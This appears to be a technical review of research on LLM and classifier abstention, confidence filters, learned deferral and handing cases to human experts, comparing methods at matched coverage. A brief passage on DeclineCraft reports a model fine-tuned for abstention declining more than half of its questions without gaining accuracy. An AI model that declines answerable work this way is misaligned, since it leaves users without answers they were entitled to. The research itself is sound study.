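Certified thresholds work with any model, however large, but their guarantees no longer hold when the data change. Guarantees that still hold after such a change require a family of rules that includes the true rule and is small enough for its members to agree. A large language model seems unlikely to meet both conditions. *reliable prediction* notes that "knows what it knows" guarantees are hard to prove for anything beyond a small set of experts or linear predictors. Computation is another obstacle. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) considers rules that require every condition in a list to hold, and shows that efficiently learning even these simple rules in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

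Some of these limits are less severe than they look. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* makes no assumption about the true rule and still obtains reliable linear classifiers, though only under certain natural distributions of inputs. For two bell-shaped classes, Ndaoud and colleagues prove that abstaining on a negligible share of cases can be enough to reach a very low error rate. The classes then need to be only a little more than half as far apart as they would if the classifier had to answer every time.

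Developers can also renew a certificate by labelling a random sample of recent cases. A bank that reads millions of cheques can easily check 3,000 accepted ones every month, but a hospital that sees 50 cases of a rare disease each year would need six years to certify even a 1% error rate. Renewal also catches problems only after the fact, so the system may have been making errors since the data changed.

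For large models, the most practical option is to certify a threshold on the best available confidence score. The certificate holds even if the score is poor, but a better score lets the model answer more inputs, so improving scores is still worthwhile. Developers can also add the mentor algorithm's distance check, which Plaut and colleagues say an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could perform. But without a known family of policies and a reliable measure of similarity, the algorithm's theorem no longer applies, and safety again depends on how well a learned signal identifies the cases the model should hand over.

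## Whether trained abstention judges better at equal answer rates

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL against models that had no confidence filter, so their results don't show whether a model trained to abstain recognises its errors better than a filter does. Testing this requires comparing the two at matched coverage, because the usual scores can favour either kind of system.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy.

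| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | 4.9 | 64 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

The bolder model gives far more right answers than the cautious one but also makes more errors. Under Chow's scheme, it scores higher until the error penalty reaches about 8.4 points. These results don't show which model's confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If the bolder model is also 99% right on its most confident 5% of answers, it can match the cautious one by raising its confidence threshold.

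Each of these scores assigns a value to abstentions. Accuracy counts them as errors, while the share of wrong answers counts them the same as right answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that abstains in words has only one point on the curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a filter's threshold so that the filter answers as many questions as that model does, then compare the selective risks.

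### Better answers or better abstentions

At a given coverage, a method can make fewer errors by answering better or by withholding more of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

Here c is the coverage and r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers every question. Answering ability, A, is the number of errors that training corrected minus the right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. Distinguishing ability, D, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

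In one test, TruthRL trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the trained model answered 72.7% of the test questions. The table compares TruthRL with a semantic-entropy filter on the starting model, using the published percentages converted into counts per 1,000 questions.

| Per 1,000 questions | Semantic-entropy filter | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the starting model | 398 | 398 |
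| Errors removed by withholding 273 answers | 237 | 235 |
| Errors removed by answering better | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL has much the lower risk, but its abstentions were no better than the filter's. The whole difference comes from better answers.

The pattern held across three models and three sets of short factual questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. The other two question sets were Natural Questions, drawn from real web searches, and PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. The models had no access to documents. The table gives the average distinguishing ability over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random withholding is inferred from the published risks.

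| What decides which answers to withhold | Withheld questions that the starting model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 55% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Whether trained abstention judges better depends heavily on the filter it is compared with. TruthRL looks far better than a filter on word probabilities, which barely beats random choice here, but no better than semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers to every question. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine cases and averaged 5.1 points.

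The near-tie doesn't show how well TruthRL recognises its own current errors, because D counts the errors of the starting model. If the model learns a fact during training but still abstains when asked about it, the formula counts that as a good abstention, even though the trained model would have been right.

Other evidence suggests that a model's decision to abstain carries little information about its errors beyond what its confidence provides. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied models that could abstain on multiple-choice questions. Whether an answer was right did not help predict abstention after the study controlled for the models' confidence signals. Internal activations predicted abstention better than the confidence measures did, so something besides measured confidence influences the choice, but it apparently has little to do with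 whether the answer is right.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, ordinary accuracy training followed by a filter should do as well. Zhang and colleagues call this method Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). Reinforcement learning gives the model +1 for a right answer and −1 otherwise, with no credit for abstaining. A confidence estimator then scores each answer. In the main version, the estimator is a logistic regression probe on the model's last hidden state.

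They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, with TruthRL at three abstention rewards, and with UCPO, which adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. All methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations, measured at the coverage of the method TAPS is compared with.

| Rival | Rival's risk | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
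|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO perform worse than even a filter on the untrained model. The comparison puts R-Tuning at a slight disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues used only its statements of being sure or unsure, although it can also produce a confidence score.

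TruthRL is the closest competitor to TAPS with a probe. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. Nearly all of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, TAPS had lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons, and its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. One possible reason is that TruthRL improved Qwen3-8B's answers by only about 3 points, compared with about 6 for each of the other models.

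The 27 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only nine combinations of model and question set, each with three similar versions of TruthRL. There are no repeated runs or error bars, and some of the wins and losses are smaller than 0.1 points. The results support a clear advantage for TAPS on the reasoning model and roughly a tie on the other two models.

A further test on Qwen3-8B favours trained abstention somewhat more. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL gave and used it to withhold some of them. On TriviaQA, the combination performed about as well as TAPS. On the other two question sets, it sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage. So abstention training may still help a very cautious system, even on the model where TAPS did best. The combination can't raise coverage above TruthRL's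 own, because when TruthRL abstains, there is no answer for the probe to recover.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the overall result. In a hand check of 300 outputs, the grading model had wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 25. The wrong rejections were split almost evenly among the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL.

### Control over the answer rate

Coverage varied by less than 5 points across TruthRL's three rewards for abstaining in eight of the nine combinations, although the rewards should produce quite different coverage. On TriviaQA, for example, the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions. Wei and colleagues had found that the same three rewards controlled coverage better in their test with retrieved documents.

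Zhang and colleagues also found an abrupt change at the other end. When abstaining earned a reward of −1, the same as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further had little effect.

Group normalisation could produce this jump. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention earns the highest reward in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether it earned 0.1 points more than an error or a full point more. On questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, a tiny reward for abstaining therefore has almost the same effect as a large one.

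Asking an ordinary model to be more careful doesn't give much control over how often it abstains, either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested eight open models with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. At a threshold of 0.75, an external filter scored better than the model's own abstentions for seven of the eight models.

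TAPS can reach any coverage, but matching a target coverage was easier in its test than it would be in deployment. Zhang and colleagues ranked the test answers by confidence and accepted exactly as many as the rival method had given. A deployed system must set its confidence threshold before the questions arrive, so its coverage may differ from the target.

### What accuracy training did to the ranking

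Accuracy training could have undermined TAPS by making the model confident about everything. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B only for right answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001, so right and wrong answers got more similar scores. Other post-training can have a similar effect without improving the answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that in four training recipes, a later training stage raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

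For TAPS, the better answers usually outweighed any damage. Zhang and colleagues compared the same filters before and after accuracy training, and risk at matched coverage fell in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. Accuracy rose in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points.

Ranking quality changed less predictably. For the two Qwen models, most changes in AUROC were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, word probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe's ranking worsened less because the researchers refitted it to each trained model. The activations evidently still contained the information about errors, although the model's outputs no longer reflected it as well.

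All nine cases in which risk rose involved semantic entropy, and the worst were at low coverage. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only 14.7% of Natural Questions, accuracy training raised risk from 19.8% to 36.9%, but with a probe, risk fell from 28.2% to 23.8%. A developer who wants a very cautious system can't assume that a more accurate model will be safer with the old filter.

### The same dispute over image classifiers

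Researchers had already debated this question for networks such as SelectiveNet, which learn to predict and reject together. Feng et al. (2023) took networks trained to abstain, ignored their learned selection scores, and instead rejected inputs whose highest class probability was low. This improved the networks' performance. Zhang and colleagues note that this result suggests learned rejection can help by producing a stronger classifier rather than a better way of choosing what to reject.

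Published results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares an ordinary network with two methods that add a class for abstaining, its own and Deep Gamblers. The table gives the errors as counts for 10,000 images at 90% coverage, converted from the error rates.

| Method | Errors on all images | Errors among 1,000 withheld | Errors among 9,000 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
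| Highest class probability | 679 | 419 | 260 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 415 | 197 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 605 | 431 | 174 |

Self-Adaptive Training made 86 fewer errors than the ordinary network on the answered images. Of that reduction, 74 came from a more accurate classifier and only 12 from rejecting more misclassified images. Deep Gamblers rejected slightly fewer misclassified images than the ordinary network did. Both methods rejected a larger share of their own errors than the ordinary network, but that is easier when there are fewer errors and still 1,000 rejections.

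In the same comparison, SelectiveNet makes fewer errors than the ordinary network at 90% coverage, but this doesn't show that its selection is better, because its classifier may be more accurate. The comparison lists an error rate of 6.79% at full coverage for both. However, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet only for coverage between 70% and 95%, so its full-coverage figure probably comes from the ordinary network and doesn't show that the two classifiers were equally accurate.

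*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) gives better support for training with rejection. Its method uses the highest class probability to guide SelectiveNet's selection score during training, which lowered the error rate at every coverage level, most of all at low coverage. But the paper attributes this to the model generalising better, which again suggests better answers rather than better judgement about when to abstain.

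The broadest comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. Filtering by the highest class probability, with one network or an ensemble, had the lowest average error, but at each coverage between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for the best result. Two filters that learn to predict the classifier's errors were among the worst, perhaps because training them left their classifiers with only half of the training data.

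Two methods with the same coverage and the same risk can reject very different cases. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven datasets with a rare class. At 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the cases SelectiveNet answered was 38% of its share in the full data, and the figure was below 50% for 11 of the methods. If the rare class is a disease, comparing methods at matched coverage alone would not show that the system mostly reads the scans of healthy people.

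### What the comparison leaves open

TAPS doesn't train the answering model to abstain, but its probe still learns from graded answers. When semantic entropy, which needs no such labels, replaces the probe, TAPS's average advantage over TruthRL shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.2. The experiments therefore support learning when to abstain outside the answering model, but they don't show that developers can skip that training altogether.

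*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* supports the same conclusion with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. It compares reinforcement learning that includes a reward for abstaining with a separate selector trained to judge the original model's answers. The table shows TriviaQA results for two of the four reinforcement-learning versions, averaged over two confidence thresholds.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
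|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one threshold per question | 31.0% | 25.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds per question | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

At almost the same coverage, the selector made far fewer errors than the model trained with one threshold per question. The version with three thresholds answered more questions than the P(True) filter at a slightly lower risk, so whether trained abstention does better again depends on which filter it is compared with. Refitting the P(True) score on the selector's training labels brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned to use information about the question and answer that the original score lacked.

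However, the selector learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions. The differences between the reinforcement-learning versions also changed direction from run to run.

All these language models are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions have short factual answers. Larger models may have better confidence signals of their own, which would help filters, but they may also learn more from a reward for abstaining. Results on single facts can't show which effect is larger.

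A better experiment would train the same starting model in two ways, once for accuracy alone and once with a reward for abstaining, using the same questions, the same compute and several runs of each. Both models would then have to answer every test question, including those the abstaining model would normally decline. This would show which of its withheld answers were wrong, which the decomposition by Zhang and colleagues can't do.

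Researchers would also fit the same kind of probe to both models, using the same number of graded answers. If the abstaining model's own decisions withheld more of its errors than its probe did at the same coverage, the model would have learned something from training that the probe missed. A tie would be harder to interpret, because the probe might be using the model's activations to detect its learned decision to abstain. The accuracy-trained model and its probe would serve as the control. If they ranked answers as well as the abstaining model did, training to abstain would not have made the model better at judging its errors.

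Tasks with many steps need a different test, because the system may have to carry out the fallback itself. For example, a coding agent that gives up halfway has to restore the files it changed, not just withhold its final message. A fair test would compare an agent trained to fall back with an accuracy-trained agent that a probe can interrupt at any step to start the same fallback, with both falling back equally often. The agent trained to fall back might still do better by avoiding risky positions early on, as GracefulRL seems to have done in Minesweeper, because a probe that only interrupts an agent can't teach it to avoid them.

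## Whether the signal holds on unfamiliar inputs

A model makes more errors on cases its training data barely covers, so deferral could help most there. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cases are familiar, with a 2% error rate, and 50 are unfamiliar, with a 40% error rate. The model then makes 19 errors on familiar cases and 20 on unfamiliar ones. A confidence score that catches 15 of the familiar errors but none of the unfamiliar ones leaves 24 errors, 20 of them on unfamiliar cases. Developers usually fit the score and its threshold to the same kind of data as the model, so they can't assume the score works on unfamiliar cases.

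### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer on inputs far enough from its training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class's logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

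A straight line outwards eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between their logits keeps growing, so the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

For example, suppose the logit for "cat" at distance d is 0.5d, the logit for "dog" is 1 + 0.3d, and all training images lie within a distance of 10.

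| Distance | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Same, at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 73% | 58% |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 95% | 73% |
| 50 | 25 | 16 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 31 | over 99.9999% | 99.8% |

Along this line, the network is more confident about an input at distance 100 than about any training image, so a confidence threshold would accept the unfamiliar input first. Temperature scaling only increases the distance at which the network becomes overconfident. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on how close an input is to the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every logit approaches zero, so in a two-class problem each class gets a probability of 50%.

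The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits and an image can't be arbitrarily far away. Still, it is a reason against filtering inputs by the confidence of a single network trained for accuracy. A linear probe on a ReLU network's activations can fail in the same way, since its score is also linear within each region. An ensemble has some protection, because its networks may assign high confidence to different classes. As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images. This also lowered its confidence on unrelated photographs, with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

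### Distorted images and unseen classes

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues introduced the standard early benchmark for confidence under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also trained a model to predict ad clicks, then randomly replaced some of the categories in its input. The table gives the median calibration error across the shifted datasets, followed by the level that a quarter of them exceeded.

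| Confidence score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Same, after temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Random switching-off of units (dropout) | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

Every method got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling on clean data helped with distorted photographs, though less as the distortion grew, and it made results worse overall on the advertisement data. Ensembles were the most robust on photographs, and using five networks gave most of the benefit.

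Developers can make up for poor calibration by resetting the threshold, but a test on bacterial DNA is more worrying. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, for which any answer would be wrong. Ensembles did best, but they were right on fewer than 65% of the sequences they classified with at least 90% confidence. A system using Chow's rule with a penalty of 9 would have answered all of these sequences.

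### Learned deferral and uncertainty scores on eye images

Ovadia and colleagues didn't test learned deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared it with uncertainty scores in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

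All seven methods used the same network design. One learned method added a class for deferring, and the other trained a small network to classify or defer from an ensemble's outputs. The five uncertainty scores came from the class probability, an ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network (which learns a range of values for each weight) and SWAG. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights a network passes through during training and samples several networks from it.

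For the images each system kept, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the system's accuracy on glaucoma images and on healthy ones. Without deferral, balanced accuracy ranged from 67% to 77%. Accuracy on glaucoma images alone ranged from 39% for the Bayesian network to 71% for SWAG, so there were many errors for deferral to catch.

On familiar images, balanced accuracy rose with the deferral rate for SWAG, the Bayesian network and the class probability, but fell for dropout. Both learned methods did well at first, then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. Blurring the test images made little difference. With moderate noise added instead, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, so the ensemble did not repeat its success in the 2019 benchmark. The learned method based on an ensemble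 got worse at every deferral rate.

The deferral rate was hard to control in both families. Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten models for each learned method, with different deferral costs, and found that slight changes in cost caused large changes in the deferral rate. On shifted images, lowering the cost of deferring sometimes made one method defer less. For the uncertainty scores, they tried 200 thresholds. Most gave deferral rates near zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything. The Bayesian network would have needed thresholds set to the fourth or fifth decimal place. This is a smaller problem for uncertainty scores because testing another threshold takes seconds, while testing another deferral cost requires training a new model.

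The study's results favour filtering over learned deferral, but less strongly than they first appear to. Its training losses assume that the expert is always right and apply a fixed penalty for each deferral, which removes the main reason for learning to defer. Its measure also penalises a system for sending glaucoma patients to a doctor, as the ensemble-based method tended to do. Suppose a system classifies 150 of 300 glaucoma images correctly, then defers 140 of those and 40 of the 150 it misses. Its accuracy on the remaining glaucoma images drops from 50% to 8%, even though it now misses 110 patients instead of 150.

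Wundram and Baumgartner also tried images from a camera that was absent from the training data. Every model classified them so badly that the researchers didn't test deferral, although a good signal would have deferred nearly all of those images. Deferral under the most realistic shift in the study therefore remains untested.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then examined what the models had learned. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They trained a probe and some additional weights to predict this probability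 before the model answered. To test the predictions on unfamiliar topics, they held out whole topics from training. In medicine, for example, they trained on surgery and pharmacology and tested on ophthalmology.

Before training, the models' stated percentage chance of being right had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-out topics, and the correlation rose for every model and dataset. Some of the rise may be due to using a probe to read the model's internal state rather than to training.

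The trained confidence turned out to combine two signals. One is accuracy and the other is consistency, meaning how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. With M options, consistency is

1 − (sum of −p ln p over the options)/ln M,

where p is the probability of each option. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. The table shows three invented questions with four options each.

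| Probabilities of the four options | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | The first | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | The second | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | The first | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If confidence follows consistency, a model with a threshold of 0.5 defers the third question and answers the other two. No threshold can separate the first question from the second, which the model will almost certainly get wrong.

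On held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions that it nearly always got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training questions included harder multiplications and easy additions, so this test was much closer to the training data than the medical one.

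Two further checks support this explanation. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (a moderate correlation of 0.49). The models also learned consistency first in training. In science and medicine, they later learned their accuracy on the individual training questions, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

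Training on graded answers can catch an error that a model makes every time, but apparently only on questions like the graded ones. This weakens the case for trained confidence, whether it comes from a probe or from a reward for honest reports. On other questions, the trained score mostly reproduces a signal that developers can get without labels, from repeated samples or the option probabilities. Yax and colleagues didn't compare the trained score with this signal at matched coverage, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of training remains on unfamiliar topics. They suggest that errors a model makes consistently may be undetectable from inside the model, because false and true beliefs can produce the same internal signal. A system would then need outside information, such as a retrieved document, to catch them.

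### Questions that have no answer

Some questions look familiar but have no answer. A school mathematics problem with one sentence missing closely resembles thousands of solvable training problems. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Others have a false premise, an unknown or subjective answer, or an answer that changed after the model's training. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

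Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. In two pairs of models that differed only in that training, abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of these reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed level or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu, an open model, saved after each training stage, and found that abstention dropped after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only right answers discourages abstention.

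Work from 2026 finds the same pattern in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models and found a wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. These models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less often. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41% when the requested object was absent but under 3% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

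A model that detects a missing premise already has the information it needs to abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed such a model's behaviour with a single training question, about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate missing. They prompted one copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained a second copy, without that instruction, to match the first copy's next-word probabilities. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 test questions.

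| Version | Answerable questions solved | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 86.1% |

When Li and Gu restored the missing rate so that the question could be answered, training on it no longer helped. The payphone question may have been a lucky choice. Of six other unanswerable questions they tried, four gave results between 80% and 83%, and two gave almost no improvement. Still, the effect extended from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science, which is much better transfer than Yax and colleagues found for accuracy, probably because a missing premise is visible in the question itself and a false belief is not.

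These results favour training a model to abstain on unanswerable questions, as does Arora and colleagues' improvement on AbstentionBench from training on mathematics alone. But such training can also make a model decline too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of questions with retrieved documents, includes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for abstention using Trust-Align. It answered 24.5% of questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for its baseline. It apparently withheld more than half of its answers, yet it was no more accurate on the questions it attempted (57.4%, compared with 60.5% for the baseline).

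### Groups where higher confidence means more errors

A confidence score can also fail on familiar data, for groups that don't fit a pattern in the training set. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five datasets with misleading patterns like this one (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020).

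Abstaining when confidence falls below a threshold can raise accuracy for one group and lower it for another. This depends on the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve. If the model is right on more than half of the group, a higher threshold raises its accuracy. If the model is right on less than half, a higher threshold lowers its accuracy, because the confident cases that remain are mostly errors.

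In the invented example below, 90% of cases belong to a majority group with an average margin of 1, and 10% belong to a minority group with an average margin of −0.25. The margins have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| Threshold | Overall accuracy | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 84% | 40% |
| 1 | 91% | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 97% | 99% | 23% |

The overall figures can look excellent while the system becomes less accurate for a minority. Jones and colleagues observed this on CelebA, where the model had to predict hair colour from photographs of faces. As coverage fell, accuracy fell for the group on which the model was already worst. Three other datasets gave mixed results. On the fifth, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst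 group's rose from 77% to 95%.

This is a problem for both confidence filters and outside guarantees, since a certified threshold or a conformal guarantee limits only the average error. The remedy that worked best was to change the predictor. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Selection then improved accuracy for every group, but the method requires knowing the groups in the training data. Franc and colleagues' advice to start from the most accurate predictor therefore needs qualifying, because the predictor with the best average accuracy may have the least trustworthy confidence for a minority group.

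### Asking for help in a new environment

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when an agent should defer to an expert, in 19 environments that included simulated robot tasks. The agent first masters a set of training tasks without help. It then faces altered tasks, such as larger mazes or harder video game levels, where a deferral rule decides at each step whether the agent or the expert acts. The score is the reward earned minus a penalty for the expert's steps, and the tests covered a range of penalty sizes.

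Developers can't tune a threshold on conditions the agent hasn't encountered yet, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the problem by training a weaker agent on fewer tasks and having the original agent act as the expert. This worked fairly well, since using the real test conditions instead improved the choice of rule only slightly in most environments. The simulation does require a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks.

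The signals themselves were less successful. No method came first in more than three environments, and one of the strongest asked for help at random, with a tuned probability. Thresholds on the agent's confidence beat a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments, which is some support for the simpler method.

To find out how much better a rule could do, Danesh and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning in the test environments, with the expert present. It did substantially better than the other methods in 10 environments. In 15, it benefited from seeing the raw observations instead of only the agent's internal features and action probabilities. They conclude that an agent trained only to perform tasks on its own doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

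This is good evidence for learned deferral, but only after the agent has worked with the expert in the new environment. Until then, a developer could have the agent ask for help often and partly at random, as Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm does, and train a better deferral rule on the resulting records. The experts here were programs, and using them carried a fixed penalty per step, so the results don't show how well the approach would work with people, who get tired and make mistakes.

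## Whether handing over makes the whole system safer

A signal can catch most of a model's errors and still leave the combined system less accurate than the person who takes over. Selective risk covers only the answered cases, but somebody has to decide the deferred ones too:

system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × fallback's error rate on deferred cases.

### Counting the deferred cases

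Suppose a model answers 80% of cases, gets 2% of those wrong, and defers the rest to a person who would get 5% of all cases wrong working alone. The deferred cases are harder than average, and the person gets 20% of them wrong. The system error is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which is worse than the person alone. Using the person's 5% average error in the formula instead would give 2.6%, which is too low.

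| Errors per 1,000 cases | Person alone | Model and person | Forecast from the person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cases the model answers | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 200 cases the model defers | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 56 | 26 |

The person makes the same 40 errors on the deferred cases with or without the model. The system does worse than the person alone because the model handles the easy cases, where it errs on 2% and the person would err on 1.25%. Adding a model therefore reduces errors only if the model is more accurate than the person on the cases it keeps.

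The comparison with the model working alone depends instead on how often the model would be wrong on the deferred cases. If it would get 45% of them wrong, it would make 106 errors in 1,000 cases without help, and deferral cuts that to 56. Its developer could truthfully report that deferral nearly halves the error rate, while a hospital that adopted the system would make more errors than before. Both comparisons take the optimal rule for deferring to an expert and apply it to whole groups of cases.

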